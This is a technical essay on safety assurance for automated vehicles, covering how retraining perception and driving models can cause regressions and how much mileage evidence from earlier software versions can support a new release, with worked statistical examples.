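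False alarms limit what such a monitor can do. Suppose 1 scene in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and the monitor flags 90 per cent of those and 1 per cent of familiar ones. In a million scenes, it would raise 90 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. A vehicle that stopped at every alarm would create a new hazard. Engineers can still use the flags to choose which recordings to label, since unfamiliar scenes are about 90 times as common among the flagged scenes as in the full set.

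Event recorders save the data from before and after a crash, a hard stop or another trigger. They give the best evidence of what happened in a particular incident, and the law may require developers to keep or report some of that data. But if a vehicle fails to detect a worker and passes close by without braking, the recorder may save nothing. Engineers can look for such cases by also recording random samples of ordinary driving, but they then have to store and label data from many uneventful miles.

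### Dynamic safety cases

A conventional safety case describes the system at release and can become outdated while vehicles are in use. Denney, Pai and Ibrahim Habli introduced the term "dynamic safety case" in 2015 for a case that developers keep current throughout the system's life. *Build, monitor, and measure your live safety case in nLoop* describes a commercial version, a tool that links a safety case to databases, issue trackers and test tools, re-evaluates the safety performance indicators when new evidence arrives, and updates the status of the claims.

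A tool can mark a claim as false without being able to write a better argument. Loba and colleagues' safety argumentation life cycle separates these two jobs. In the first phase, baselining, engineers choose a general argument structure that could suit many vehicles. In the evolution phase, they adapt it to the product by filling in placeholders, removing irrelevant parts and adding missing ones. The continuous maintenance phase begins when the vehicle enters service.

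Problems found during maintenance may lead engineers to recalibrate an SPI, revise the vehicle's argument or correct the general structure. Suppose a truck's argument includes a claim that the truck recognises when it has left its ODD, but no claim that it then stops safely. Engineers would add the missing claim to both this truck's argument and the general structure, so that the next project doesn't have the same gap. The life cycle is a proposal with one small worked example, and people still have to make the structural changes.

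Belle and colleagues want to automate more, with software that would generate new claims from sensor data while the vehicle drives. The vehicle might pull over if confidence fell below a limit. They acknowledge that some of the necessary checks take a lot of computing and may be too slow for a moving vehicle. They had not built the system when they wrote their position paper.

Even with people in charge, the amount of data is a problem. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), which covers AI systems in general, lists as problems too much operational evidence, the difficulty of updating arguments automatically and a lack of common standards and tools. Buysse, Tloul and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, report that practical applications are still scarce.

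### CERTAIN and monitoring after approval

Authorities have a related problem, since a vehicle they have approved may later run different software. A UN working party is developing an assessment method with five parts: simulation, track tests, road tests, an audit and monitoring in service. Op den Camp and de Gelder note that earlier European projects concentrated on the three kinds of testing. CERTAIN, an EU-funded project that began in 2025 and is due to run until 2028, deals with monitoring in service. Its method should give an early indication when a vehicle responds differently than expected from its safety assessment, including after an over-the-air update.

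Applus+ IDIADA coordinates the CERTAIN project, and its *CERTAIN Project* describes the company's work on monitoring tools and on software for testing automated motorway driving. CORDIS, the EU's project database, lists four real-world use cases covering cars and commercial vehicles. According to Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026), existing periodic inspections were not designed for such systems, and assessment in use was still "conceptual, not yet operational" in April 2026. I-SENSE Group's *I-SENSE brings V2X expertise to the CERTAIN General Assembly* (2026) reports that by June the partners were moving from defining the method to demonstrating it. CERTAIN therefore suggests that European institutions take the approach seriously, but it has not yet shown that the approach works.

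### Risk to the public while developers learn

Road workers do not choose to take part in a developer's learning process, and they may be hurt by a weakness that the next version fixes. Koopman objects that a good overall balance of risk ignores who bears the risk, and that objection applies here. Koopman (2024) also rules out any behaviour that would justify a recall, even if the net risk is acceptable. A detector that prevented many collisions between cars but regularly missed workers in dark clothing would be unacceptable for both reasons.

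Supporters reply that the safety argument should already be sufficient before operating data is added to it. Johansson and Koopman, for example, require the initial deployment to be safe. The SafeOps proposal is harder to judge, because a lower first level of assurance could mean less evidence for an equally safe vehicle. But having less evidence still raises the expected risk to the public. Suppose a vehicle either just meets its risk limit or has a hidden defect that makes it ten times as dangerous. If the developer is 99 per cent sure there is no defect, the expected risk is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 10, or 1.09 times the limit. At 90 per cent, it is 1.9 times the limit. A developer that releases with less confidence should therefore compensate with slower speeds, easier roads or fewer miles, and the supporters' reply is convincing only if the developer does so.

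### Rare events and early warning

Serious crashes are so rare that a fleet may drive for years before engineers can detect a problem by counting them. Leading indicators, such as late detections of road workers, are meant to reveal problems sooner. Suppose a fleet meets 5,000 road workers a week, detects 1 per cent of them late and hits a worker once in every 10,000 late detections. It would have 50 late detections a week, but a collision only about once in four years. If an update doubled the rate of late detections, engineers could see the change within a week or two.

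This works only if late detections do predict collisions. UL 4600 therefore strongly recommends comparing what the leading indicators predicted with what the lagging ones later showed. Ratiu and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no set of SPIs that can cover an open environment, that engineers may not find a cause in time, and that a restriction may come too late or be too mild to prevent harm.

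Ratiu and colleagues propose "meta-SPIs" to check whether the indicators are working. One detects losses that occurred without any warning from the lower-level SPIs, but by then someone may already have been hurt. Another, more useful for prevention, detects new SPI breaches that arrive before engineers have finished analysing the previous ones. That would show that the safety team cannot keep up and that the company should restrict the service immediately. The researchers had not yet validated these checks in practice.

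### Fast fixes and weak first releases

A company that can send out a correction within days may be tempted to release software before it is ready, but the correction will not help people already harmed by the first release. Nouri and colleagues conclude from accident reports that companies have sometimes put speed and innovation ahead of safety, as with the Boeing 737 MAX.

A developer can reduce the temptation by setting the SPI thresholds and the response to a breach before release, so that shipping a patch does not count as the whole response. It can also react quickly without rushing a software change. BMW has criteria for closing a stretch of road to the system, so it can act without waiting for new code, and its engineers have time to put the correction through the normal release process.

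## Whether the effects of retraining can be confined

A team that reassesses only part of a system needs to know everything a change affects. With ordinary code, it can often find out. If an engineer edits the rule for flashing amber lights, the code for the other rules stays the same, and a tool can list every function that calls the edited one. Nobody can make such a list for a neural network, because the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) help compute the output for every image, and training on a few new images may change all the weights.

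### How a fix changes unrelated behaviour

A real detector has millions of weights, but a toy detector with two can show how retraining on one kind of object affects another. The toy detector scores each object as 2 × uprightness + 1 × reflectiveness and reports a person when the score exceeds 1.5. A crouching road worker with an uprightness of 0.2 and a reflectiveness of 1 scores 1.4, so the detector misses him. A traffic cone with values of 0.1 and 0.9 scores 1.1 and is correctly ignored. Training on pictures of road workers then raises the second weight from 1 to 1.5. The worker now scores 1.9 and is detected, but the cone scores 1.55 and is wrongly reported as a person, even though the new pictures contained no cones.

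In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google called the problem the CACE principle, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A model mixes its inputs, so a shift in one can alter how the model uses all the others. The principle also covers the selection of training data, the sampling method and the rule for when to stop training.

Schnelle and Favaro's *ADS standardization landscape* is the source of the doubts that Nouri and colleagues mention in their review about the practicality of CACE ("changing anything changes everything"). These doubts make most sense if CACE is treated as a rule for assurance. If every change counted as a change to everything, correcting one label in the training data would require as much work as building a new vehicle. Sculley and colleagues did not propose such a rule, and suggested isolating models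 where a problem divides naturally and measuring each new version's behaviour on separate slices of the data. Engineers have to measure the actual effects of a change because CACE describes only what it might affect.

### Negative flips

A negative flip is a test case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as the fraction of all test cases that are negative flips. A positive flip is the reverse, and the change in accuracy equals the positive flip rate minus the negative flip rate.

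Suppose a team tests the old and the retrained pedestrian detector on the same 10,000 people (the figures are invented).

| Group | People | Old model finds | New model finds | Positive flips | Negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road workers | 300 | 240 | 291 | 54 | 3 |
| Wheelchair users | 100 | 97 | 88 | 1 | 10 |
| Everyone else | 9,600 | 9,504 | 9,510 | 38 | 32 |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,841 | 9,889 | 93 | 45 |

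After retraining, the detector's accuracy rises from 98.41 to 98.89 per cent, and it finds 97 per cent of road workers, up from 80 per cent. The negative flip rate is only 0.45 per cent. But the detector now misses 12 per cent of wheelchair users, up from 3 per cent.

Chance is an unlikely explanation, because if flips in either direction were equally likely, 10 or more losses among 11 flips would occur about 0.6 per cent of the time. But a team that compares 200 groups should expect about one such result by chance, so it would need fresh images of wheelchair users to be sure. It would also need to have labelled wheelchair users as a group, or it would see only the better average.

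Two updates with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how many negative flips they cause, meaning cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) gives an example in which two updates have the same net effect on ten old cases, but one causes a single negative flip and the other causes three. Old test results are a poorer guide to the new model after the second update. Ordinary tests can also miss flips. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes updates that make a model easier to fool with a small disturbance that the old model resisted.

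### Regressions measured in driving models

The most direct evidence from driving comes from Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*. They retrained three public driving models to handle pedestrians who step out from behind a vehicle. The original data had no such scenes, so the researchers inserted pedestrians and parked vehicles into reconstructions of real streets. They then used a rule-based expert to generate driving demonstrations for the models in these scenes.

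After retraining, one of the models, AutoVLA, did better in an open-loop test, in which it produced plans at fixed points along the expert's route. The share of plans without a collision rose from 26 to 58 per cent, and the model's error on ordinary driving fell by 13 per cent. It did worse in a closed-loop test, in which the simulated car followed the model's plans, so each decision affected the model's later inputs. The car hit the pedestrian in 75 per cent of the scenarios, up from 36 per cent before retraining. A team that relied on the open-loop results would have approved a model that was about twice as likely to hit someone in the situation it was meant to handle. Two rounds of closed-loop training then cut the collision rate to 12 per cent.

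Another model, ReCogDrive, improved in both kinds of simulation. On a test track with a pedestrian dummy, the original version passed safely in one run out of five, the version with open-loop training in four, and the version with additional closed-loop training in two. Five runs are too few to rank the versions, but the two retrained versions came out in the same order when tested on camera images recorded at the track. On those images, 78 per cent of the original model's plans were free of collisions, compared with 99 per cent after open-loop training and 65 per cent after the additional closed-loop training. The version with closed-loop training had the best results in the simulator, so the simulator alone would not have revealed the problem.

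Luo and colleagues also trained the retrained models on a second skill, stopping at stop signs, and then repeated the open-loop pedestrian test. AutoVLA's share of collision-free plans barely changed, from 57.9 to 56.9 per cent. ReCogDrive's fell from 76.5 to 66.9 per cent after two rounds and recovered to 73.3 per cent after four. They conclude that both models largely kept the earlier skill. That is a fair summary for research on training methods, but a safety case would have to account for training on stop signs making ReCogDrive three percentage points worse at avoiding pedestrians. These are net changes, so the number of negative flips may have been higher.

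Retraining does not always worsen performance on old data. *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (2026) reports retraining an anomaly detector on a mixture of old and new data. Its F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, rose from 0.52 to about 0.65 on the new data and from 0.64 to 0.69 on the old. These scores are averages, so the retrained detector may still get some cases wrong that it previously got right.

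### Training methods that reduce regressions

The simplest precaution is to keep training on the old data. *Incremental Learning of Object Detectors without Catastrophic Forgetting* (2017) shows that when engineers add a class, such as horses, to a detector without training on all the classes together, its performance on the old classes can drop sharply. Luo and colleagues drew 80 per cent of their training samples from the original driving data. They also rejected any version whose error on ordinary driving was more than 10 per cent above the original model's.

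The other precaution was to pair each pedestrian scene with the same scene without the pedestrian. Training ReCogDrive without the pedestrian-free scenes raised its share of collision-free plans from 75 to 94 per cent. But the model learned to slow down everywhere, so on a clear road it planned to cover only 22 per cent of the expert's distance, compared with 67 per cent when those scenes were included.

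Several methods use the old model itself.

- Distillation adds a penalty to training whenever the new model's outputs move away from the old model's. Engineers can apply it to cases the old model handled well.
- Weight interpolation, the remedy in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023), blends the two sets of weights. With a blend of (1 − α) × old + α × new, a small α keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour.
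- Some researchers keep both models running and choose between their answers, or combine them, case by case. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) lists this approach alongside distillation, ensembles of several models and training under an explicit limit on negative flips.

Protecting a model's old behaviour can make retraining less effective. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) addresses cases in which the model scores the right answer so slightly above another that a small shift reverses their order. Preserving a wide margin for the old classes reduces negative flips (new errors on inputs the old model classified correctly), but the model may then learn the new classes less well.

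A team that finds no negative flips in 10,000 representative encounters can be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. A fleet that meets 50,000 pedestrians a day could therefore still average up to 15 negative flips a day.

### Fixed interfaces

Developers try to keep a change in one model from affecting the rest of the vehicle. A safety contract can limit how often a detector misses pedestrians, and a team can test each retrained version against that limit. The contract also needs a limit on consecutive misses, because an average rate does not show how misses are grouped. Suppose the detector processes ten frames per second and may miss pedestrians in 1 per cent of them. The old version's misses were isolated, and the tracker bridged the gaps. The new version misses just as many frames, but in runs of 20. A pedestrian then goes undetected for two seconds, in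 which a vehicle at 50 km/h travels 28 metres.

A more accurate detector can also cause problems. Sculley and colleagues warn that a model may adapt to errors in its inputs and then perform worse when those errors are corrected. Suppose the old detector placed pedestrians 1 metre too close, so a learned planner that aimed to stop 1 metre short of them actually stopped 2 metres away. With an accurate detector, the vehicle would stop only 1 metre away. Both detectors would satisfy a contract that allowed position errors of up to 1.2 metres.

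*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) reports a test of one such guarantee in the CARLA driving simulator. The vehicle completed all 54 scenarios safely with perfect perception, but only 9 with learned perception. The researchers then used data to build a contract that gives the range of true situations consistent with each perceived one, and used it to correct the perception during the drive. This made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios safe. In the other 12, the perception errors fell outside the contract, so the guarantee no longer applied. A retrained model makes different errors, so a team would need new data to check that the contract still described them.

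### Monitors, second sensors and frozen parts

Retraining the main software can affect the protection provided by a runtime monitor, even one with its own source of information, because the number of mistakes the monitor has to catch depends on that software. Suppose the main software makes one dangerous mistake every 10,000 kilometres and the monitor catches 99 in 100, so one gets through every million kilometres. If retraining makes mistakes ten times as frequent, one gets through every 100,000 kilometres, even though the monitor has not changed.

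With redundant sensors, the important figure is how often they miss the same person. Suppose that in 10,000 encounters the old camera model missed 30 people, and the lidar missed one of those 30. The retrained model misses only 20, but the lidar misses four of those. The camera now misses a third fewer people, but the vehicle overlooks four instead of one. Sculley and colleagues describe this effect in any combination of models whose errors become more alike. A team must therefore repeat the joint test of all the sensors after retraining the model for one of them.

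A separate detector could still help a great deal. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) tests whether driving models react to pedestrians and cars inserted in their path. An off-the-shelf detector recognised 99.3 per cent of the visible inserted objects, while driving models often failed to respond. Models that use a single camera frame also failed to brake for real stationary vehicles. A separate detector could have supplied the missing warning, though that figure does not measure how often it would have raised false alarms.

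Engineers can also freeze part of a system, which means leaving its weights unchanged while they train the rest. A frozen detector gives the same output for the same image, so its test results remain valid, but the vehicle's behaviour can still change. In ReCogDrive, Luo and colleagues froze the part that interprets images and retrained only the planner, yet training it on stop signs still made it worse at avoiding pedestrians. A new planner also drives the car to different positions, where the frozen part receives images that its earlier tests did not cover.

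Developers can freeze the whole detector and train a small extra model to correct its output for road workers. Sculley and colleagues call a series of such additions a correction cascade. Each correction depends on the errors of the model beneath it, and eventually improving any one model makes the whole system worse. Frozen parts also become outdated as streets change.

### End-to-end models and Assurance 2.0

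An end-to-end network has few internal boundaries where engineers could place a contract. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, by researchers at the University of Warwick and an engineer at Wayve, instead divides the safety case by the work that went into the system. It builds on Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby that adds side claims and defeaters to the usual claims, arguments and evidence. A side claim justifies a step in the reasoning. A defeater is a specific reason why the argument might be wrong, and the team must either refute it or openly accept the remaining risk.

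For a retrained network, the main claim might be that the vehicle stops for road workers, with simulated encounters as evidence. A side claim would be that the simulated workers resemble real ones. A defeater would be that retraining has made the network worse at noticing wheelchair users, and a count of negative flips in that group would be a suitable answer.

The framework divides the argument into three phases (requirements, testing and use after deployment), and then into 15 steps. For each step, the team argues in five subcases that the people, tools, methods, materials (including training data and documents) and organisational environment are suitable. Another five subcases assess how well the team has measured these factors, which makes at least 150 subcases in all.

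The researchers applied parts of the framework to Wayve's end-to-end system, AV2.0, working through the materials for requirements, testers and post-deployment methods. When the network changes, the team assesses how this affects hazards, functions and uses, repeats simulation and scenario tests, and updates the safety case.

After retraining, such a team could keep the subcases on testers' qualifications and most of those on tools, and it would need new ones for the data and the test results. Reusing subcases saves paperwork, but it does not confine the effects on driving, because no subcase corresponds to a part of the network that retraining leaves unchanged. The evidence in the case study consists largely of CVs, review reports and audits, and the researchers acknowledge that their qualitative measures are insufficient for complex evidence. The framework can help a team notice a missing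 argument, but it does not justify skipping a driving test after retraining an end-to-end model.

### Changes that a team can treat as local

The best evidence that a change is local is that the outputs stay the same. If engineers move a model with the same weights into a new software build, they can replay stored images and compare every output with the old one. A retrained model fails this test because retraining is meant to change its outputs. For software unrelated to driving, Nouri and colleagues describe hypervisors, which separate programs that share a processor.

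*Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* grades changes by how much work they require. In the easiest case, all the evidence remains valid and engineers only update a parameter. In a harder case, some evidence is no longer valid and engineers have to restore it, for instance by collecting more data. Some changes, such as replacing a detector that draws boxes around objects with a model that labels every pixel, require a new argument. The researchers note that even in the easiest case, the argument may have gaps and engineers may need to repeat some tests.

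The experiments with driving models support roughly the following division.

| Change | Evidence that can usually stay | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|
| New message on the passenger screen | All driving tests | Check that the screen software cannot disturb the driving software |
| Same weights in a new software build | Model tests, if the outputs match | Timing on the vehicle's computer |
| Retrained detector behind a fixed interface | Hardware analyses and tests of unchanged components | All detector tests, joint sensor tests and closed-loop driving tests |
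| Retrained planner with frozen perception | Perception tests on the same images | Driving tests in all situations, including those unrelated to the fix |
| Retrained end-to-end network | Hardware analyses and evidence on staff and tools | Driving tests in all situations, in simulation and on the track |

When a problem near construction zones is urgent, the team can slow vehicles there as a stopgap. This is a more confined change than retraining because it leaves every weight unchanged, although the team still has to test how following traffic reacts. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) recommends weighing the risk of an update against the risk of not updating, and slowing vehicles reduces the risk of not updating.

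## How much evidence from earlier versions still counts

After retraining a detector, a team can repeat its simulations and track tests on the new version within days, but not the fleet's miles on public roads. Those miles are the most realistic evidence in the safety case and the slowest to collect, so a developer has good reason to keep counting miles driven with an earlier version.

### Miles needed to show a low death rate

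Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without a death, and deaths occur at random at a constant rate of r per mile. The probability of no deaths over that distance is e^(−rn). Engineers set this probability to 0.05 and solve for r, which gives a 95 per cent upper bound of −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n, on the death rate. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no deaths would be less than 5 per cent.

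Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to road deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016), using the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as their benchmark. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an automated vehicle is at least as safe, a developer needs 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million, miles without a death. A hypothetical fleet driving 2 million miles a week would take about 137 weeks, and it would have to run the same software throughout.

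If the company releases a new version every two weeks, each version drives only 4 million miles. If no one dies over that distance, the upper bound is still 75 deaths per 100 million miles, almost 70 times the human rate. The vehicle is probably much safer than that, but 4 million miles is too few to show it. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that if someone did die, the developer would have to change the vehicle, which could make the data on deaths obsolete.

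The rates of more common events are easier to measure. Suppose human drivers have one injury crash per million miles and the robotaxis have one per 5 million (both figures are invented). In five weeks on one version, the fleet drives 10 million miles and has two injury crashes, where human drivers would have had ten. The 95 per cent upper bound for two crashes is 0.63 per million miles, so five weeks is long enough for the developer to show that this version has injury crashes less often than human drivers do.

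It is much harder to show that the new version is no worse than the one before it. If an update raised the injury-crash rate from 0.2 to 0.3 per million miles, an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change would require roughly 140 million miles of driving. The fleet would take 70 weeks to cover that distance, during which there would be 35 releases. The vehicles would still crash far less often than human drivers, so comparing them with humans would not reveal the problem either.

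### Restarting the count or pooling versions

If a developer restarts the mileage count at every release, no version drives enough miles to support a claim about its fatality rate. Pooling the versions brings the total to 275 million miles in 137 weeks, but the formula assumes a constant fatality rate, and engineers have been updating the software in order to change that rate. Without a reason to think the versions are alike, the pooled figure describes only their average, weighted by how far each one drove.

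Zhao and colleagues consider one reason evidence from earlier versions might still count. Many vehicles have a fairly simple safety subsystem without machine learning, for example one that stops the vehicle when an obstacle is too close. If this subsystem prevents most serious crashes and stays the same, the overall rate of serious crashes might stay roughly constant while the learned parts change. Zhao and colleagues treat this only as a first approximation, because a retrained model changes which dangerous situations the subsystem must handle.

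Engineers can also assume that the rate follows a trend. Zhao and colleagues tried eight software reliability growth models, which predict the next failure from the intervals between past ones. They used data from 51 months of Waymo's tests on public roads, during which human drivers took over from the software 528 times. Most of the models were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. After the researchers corrected each model for its past errors, most of the models predicted about 7,000 to 8,000 miles until the next takeover.

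Such a forecast helps a company plan its tests, but it is weakest just after an update. The update may have broken the trend, perhaps by sharply raising the failure rate, and the model cannot reflect this until the next failure. Takeovers are also a poor measure of safety, because test drivers may come to trust the software as it improves and fail to take over when they should.

### Waymo's crash record

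Waymo's safety record pools miles driven by different software versions. The company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). That distance is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but their calculation is about deaths and assumes that the vehicle never changes.

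Such a record depends little on the newest software, as an invented example shows. Suppose human drivers would have had one injury crash per million miles, or 270 in total. A reduction of 82 per cent leaves about 49. If the newest version drove the last 4 million miles and was no better than a human driver, it would have had about four crashes instead of the expected 0.7, bringing the total to about 52. The reduction would fall only from 82 to 81 per cent, although the newest version was more than five times as likely to crash as its predecessors.

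The record is still strong evidence that Waymo's versions have, on average, been much better than people at avoiding injury crashes. The same company built and reviewed the newest version by similar methods, so it is reasonable to expect that version to be good too. There is less reason to expect this after a large change, such as a switch from many small models to a few large ones. Separate figures for each version would help identify a bad one, though most versions would have too few crashes for a precise estimate.

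### "Proven in use"

Safety engineers call an argument from past operation "proven in use". IEC 61508, a functional safety standard for many industries, accepts it only if the system and its conditions of use are identical to those in the record. Under that rule, the operating record of an earlier version does not count for a retrained detector. ISO 26262 also allows arguments of this kind for existing software components.

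Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, regard discarding the evidence from earlier versions as defensible but wasteful. After even a small change, the old record is no longer a sample of the new system's behaviour. But small changes rarely make a system drastically less reliable, so the record is still relevant. It is hard to work out how much less it should count.

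Other industries already accept weaker links between an old system and its replacement. French railway law requires a changed system to be "globally at least equivalent" to its predecessor, and American regulators have a simplified approval route for medical devices that are "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, found that nobody seemed to have formalised these ideas mathematically. They also describe how engineers reused the Ariane 4 rocket's inertial platform in Ariane 5, wrongly believing that the new rocket would place no greater demands on it. A robotaxi company that moves unchanged software to a city with heavier rain relies on the same kind of belief.

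The count from earlier versions is most useful for parts that the update doesn't change. Jaradat and Punnekkat, in *Using Safety Contracts to Verify Design Assumptions During Runtime*, compare the hardware failure rates that engineers assumed with those observed in operation. If a part fails more often than its contract allows, engineers go back to the fault tree and the safety argument. They could keep a running count of failed brake sensors through a software update, as long as the new software doesn't put more strain on the brakes.

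### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference is a compromise between restarting and pooling. Before the test miles are driven, an assessor expresses her beliefs about the failure rate as a probability distribution, called the prior. She then updates it with the results. The prior can draw on earlier versions, simulation and design reviews. But a record with no failures contains little information, so the updated estimate depends heavily on the exact shape of the prior, and few assessors could justify one shape over another.

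In conservative Bayesian inference, developed largely at City, University of London, the assessor needs to state only a few prior beliefs that she can defend. Many priors are compatible with those beliefs, and she uses the one that gives the least favourable result.

Zhao and colleagues work through an example using Kalra and Paddock's benchmark, a death rate for human drivers of p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. The developer wants a vehicle a hundred times safer, with a rate of ε = 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰. Before road testing, the assessor is 90 per cent confident that the vehicle meets this goal, and she makes no claim about the other 10 per cent.

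- In the least favourable prior, the vehicle either only just meets the goal, with a rate of ε (90 per cent), or is only just worse than a human driver, with a rate of p (10 per cent). A much worse vehicle would soon reveal itself, so it would be a less awkward case.
- The odds in favour of the good vehicle therefore start at 9 to 1.
- A clean record is more likely with the good vehicle. After n miles without a death, the odds have grown to 9 × e^((p − ε)n).
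- Confidence of 95 per cent means odds of 19 to 1, so n = ln(19/9)/(p − ε), or about 69 million miles.

That is a quarter of the 275 million miles, and the illustrative fleet would drive it in 35 weeks. An assessor who began with 10 per cent confidence would need 476 million miles. The "95 per cent" also has a different meaning in each approach. In Kalra and Paddock's calculation, it describes how unlikely a clean record would be if the vehicle were worse than the limit. Here it is the probability that the vehicle is within the limit, given what the assessor believed at the start.

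The saving comes entirely from the initial 90 per cent confidence that the vehicle is a hundred times safer than a human driver, which is a bold claim. Zhao and colleagues suggest that engineers could partly support it by verifying a simple safety subsystem, but they say that how to justify such strong beliefs remains unsolved.

A single death in the record would greatly increase the miles required. The same formula then gives about 1.6 billion miles, on the researchers' assumption that no vehicle can do better than one death per 10¹⁵ miles. The 90 per cent might refer to an almost perfect vehicle, for which a death would be nearly impossible, so a death is strong evidence that the vehicle is the bad one.

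### Evidence for a replacement that is probably better

For an update, the assessor also needs to state how confident she is that the new version is no worse than the old one. Littlewood and colleagues studied systems that must act on demand, such as those for emergency shutdown. Suppose she is 99 per cent sure that the old system fails on at most 1 demand in 1,000, and 90 per cent sure that the new one is no worse. Before any tests, the new system's expected probability of failure could be as high as 11 per cent, because she has set no limit on how often it might fail if she is wrong. After 10 tests without a failure, the worst case falls to 0.5 per cent, and after 1,000 it falls to 0.104 per cent.

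The worst case then stops improving at 0.1 per cent, however many more tests the new system passes, because she said only that the old system was at least that good and that the new one was no worse. To get a lower figure, she must say more about the old system, such as how likely it is to have no faults. That may be possible for a simple shutdown system, but it is hardly credible for a pedestrian detector.

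Littlewood and colleagues also warn against using what is known about the old system as the prior for the new one, even when the assessor is certain that the new one is better. The result is too optimistic, though the assessor may think it cautious. The new system may have improved only from terrible to mediocre, and a mediocre system can pass many tests that a terrible one would fail. In one of their examples, after 10,000 tests without a failure, this method gives an expected failure probability of about 8 in 100,000, compared with 14 in 100,000 from the cautious calculation.

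Salako and colleagues extended the method to confidence that a death rate is within a limit, such as one per 100 million miles, and their formulas also apply to a vehicle. Suppose the old version drove 270 million miles without a death. For each version, the assessor is 90 per cent confident that the rate is at most one death per 10 billion miles. She wants to be 95 per cent confident that the new version's rate is at most one per 100 million.

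| Confidence that the new version is no worse | New miles needed without a death | Weeks at 2 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|
| Old record ignored | 75 million | 38 |
| 80% | 90 million | 45 |
| 95% | 21 million | 10 |
| 99% | None | 0 |

At 99 per cent, the old record is enough for release. At 80 per cent, it increases the number of new miles required. This happens because the assessor's statements allow for a nearly perfect old version followed by a new one that is not, and a long clean record makes a nearly perfect old version more likely. Even at 95 per cent, old miles help only up to about 460 million, and any beyond that increase the number of new miles required. An assessor who finds this absurd has to explain why a very good old version makes a good new one more likely. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini,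 2022) continues this line of work.

Whether old evidence counts therefore depends largely on the figure in the first column. Salako and colleagues would base it on how often similar fixes have made a system less reliable. To justify 99 per cent from that history alone, a developer would need about 300 comparable updates with no setbacks, which would take more than 11 years at one update every two weeks. The developer would also have to know that none of those updates had raised the death rate, which nobody can measure for a single version. Luo and colleagues tested retrained driving models and found that a fix sometimes made a model worse at the task it was meant to improve, which is a reason to choose a lower figure.

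### Confidence for the next few weeks

A company with frequent releases may need to know only whether a version is likely to get through the next few weeks without a serious crash, not how safe it would be over hundreds of millions of miles. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) calculate how far ahead a company can be confident of avoiding such a crash, and call this distance the confidence horizon.

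The simplest version of their argument starts from the probability that the driving software has no dangerous fault. If an assessor puts this at 92 per cent, then after any amount of driving without a mishap, she can be 95 per cent confident that there will be none in the next five times as much driving. If she puts it at 82 per cent, she can have the same confidence only for as much driving as has already been done.

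Suppose a developer installs an update in 1 per cent of its fleet and trusts the 92 per cent figure. After a first week without incident, the updated vehicles can drive five times as much, so 5 per cent of the fleet gets the update in the second week. The updated vehicles have then driven 6 per cent of what the whole fleet drives in a week, which supports 30 per cent of the fleet in the third week. By the end of that week the total is 36 per cent, enough for the whole fleet in the fourth. A company that releases every two weeks would replace the update before it reached most of the vehicles.

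In the first week after a release there is no driving record, so confidence rests only on evidence from before the release. The public bears the risk of relying on that evidence each time the record restarts. Bishop and colleagues accept that their model holds only between upgrades, unless the developer can show convincingly that a change does not reduce safety. The developer can then count the miles driven before the change.

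They consider the assumption of no dangerous faults plausible for, say, a driverless crane in a factory, but not for a car on public roads. For the car, they start from a very low failure rate instead of zero and use the method only for early testing. In their example, one test vehicle drives in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third, each time with 90 per cent confidence of no mishap. One mishap would eliminate that confidence, which they think is right so early on. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives worst-case probabilities of future operation without failure for a broader set of priors.

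### What the records leave out

All these calculations take the record at face value. Salako and Muhammad examine what happens when the operating record lacks detail. They consider a monitor that either allows the vehicle's planned movement or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by allowing a dangerous movement, and a log may count failures without recording which kind each was.

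Not knowing the type of mistake makes no difference if there are no failures, but after one failure it can greatly change how much more evidence an assessor needs. In one example, which uses extreme reliability targets, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one mistake. An assessor who doesn't know the type of mistake calculates that roughly 10 billion more correct decisions would restore her confidence. If she does know the type, she needs about 10 trillion in the worst case. If she also thinks it possible that a good monitor would never make that type of mistake, no number of correct decisions is enough.

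An assessor can use a conservative method and still reach an optimistic answer if the log doesn't record the type of each failure. The assessor can avoid this by repeating the calculation for every possible mix of failure types and keeping the worst result. Recording the type from the start is easier, although someone then has to decide whether each intervention was necessary, sometimes by simulating what would have happened without it.

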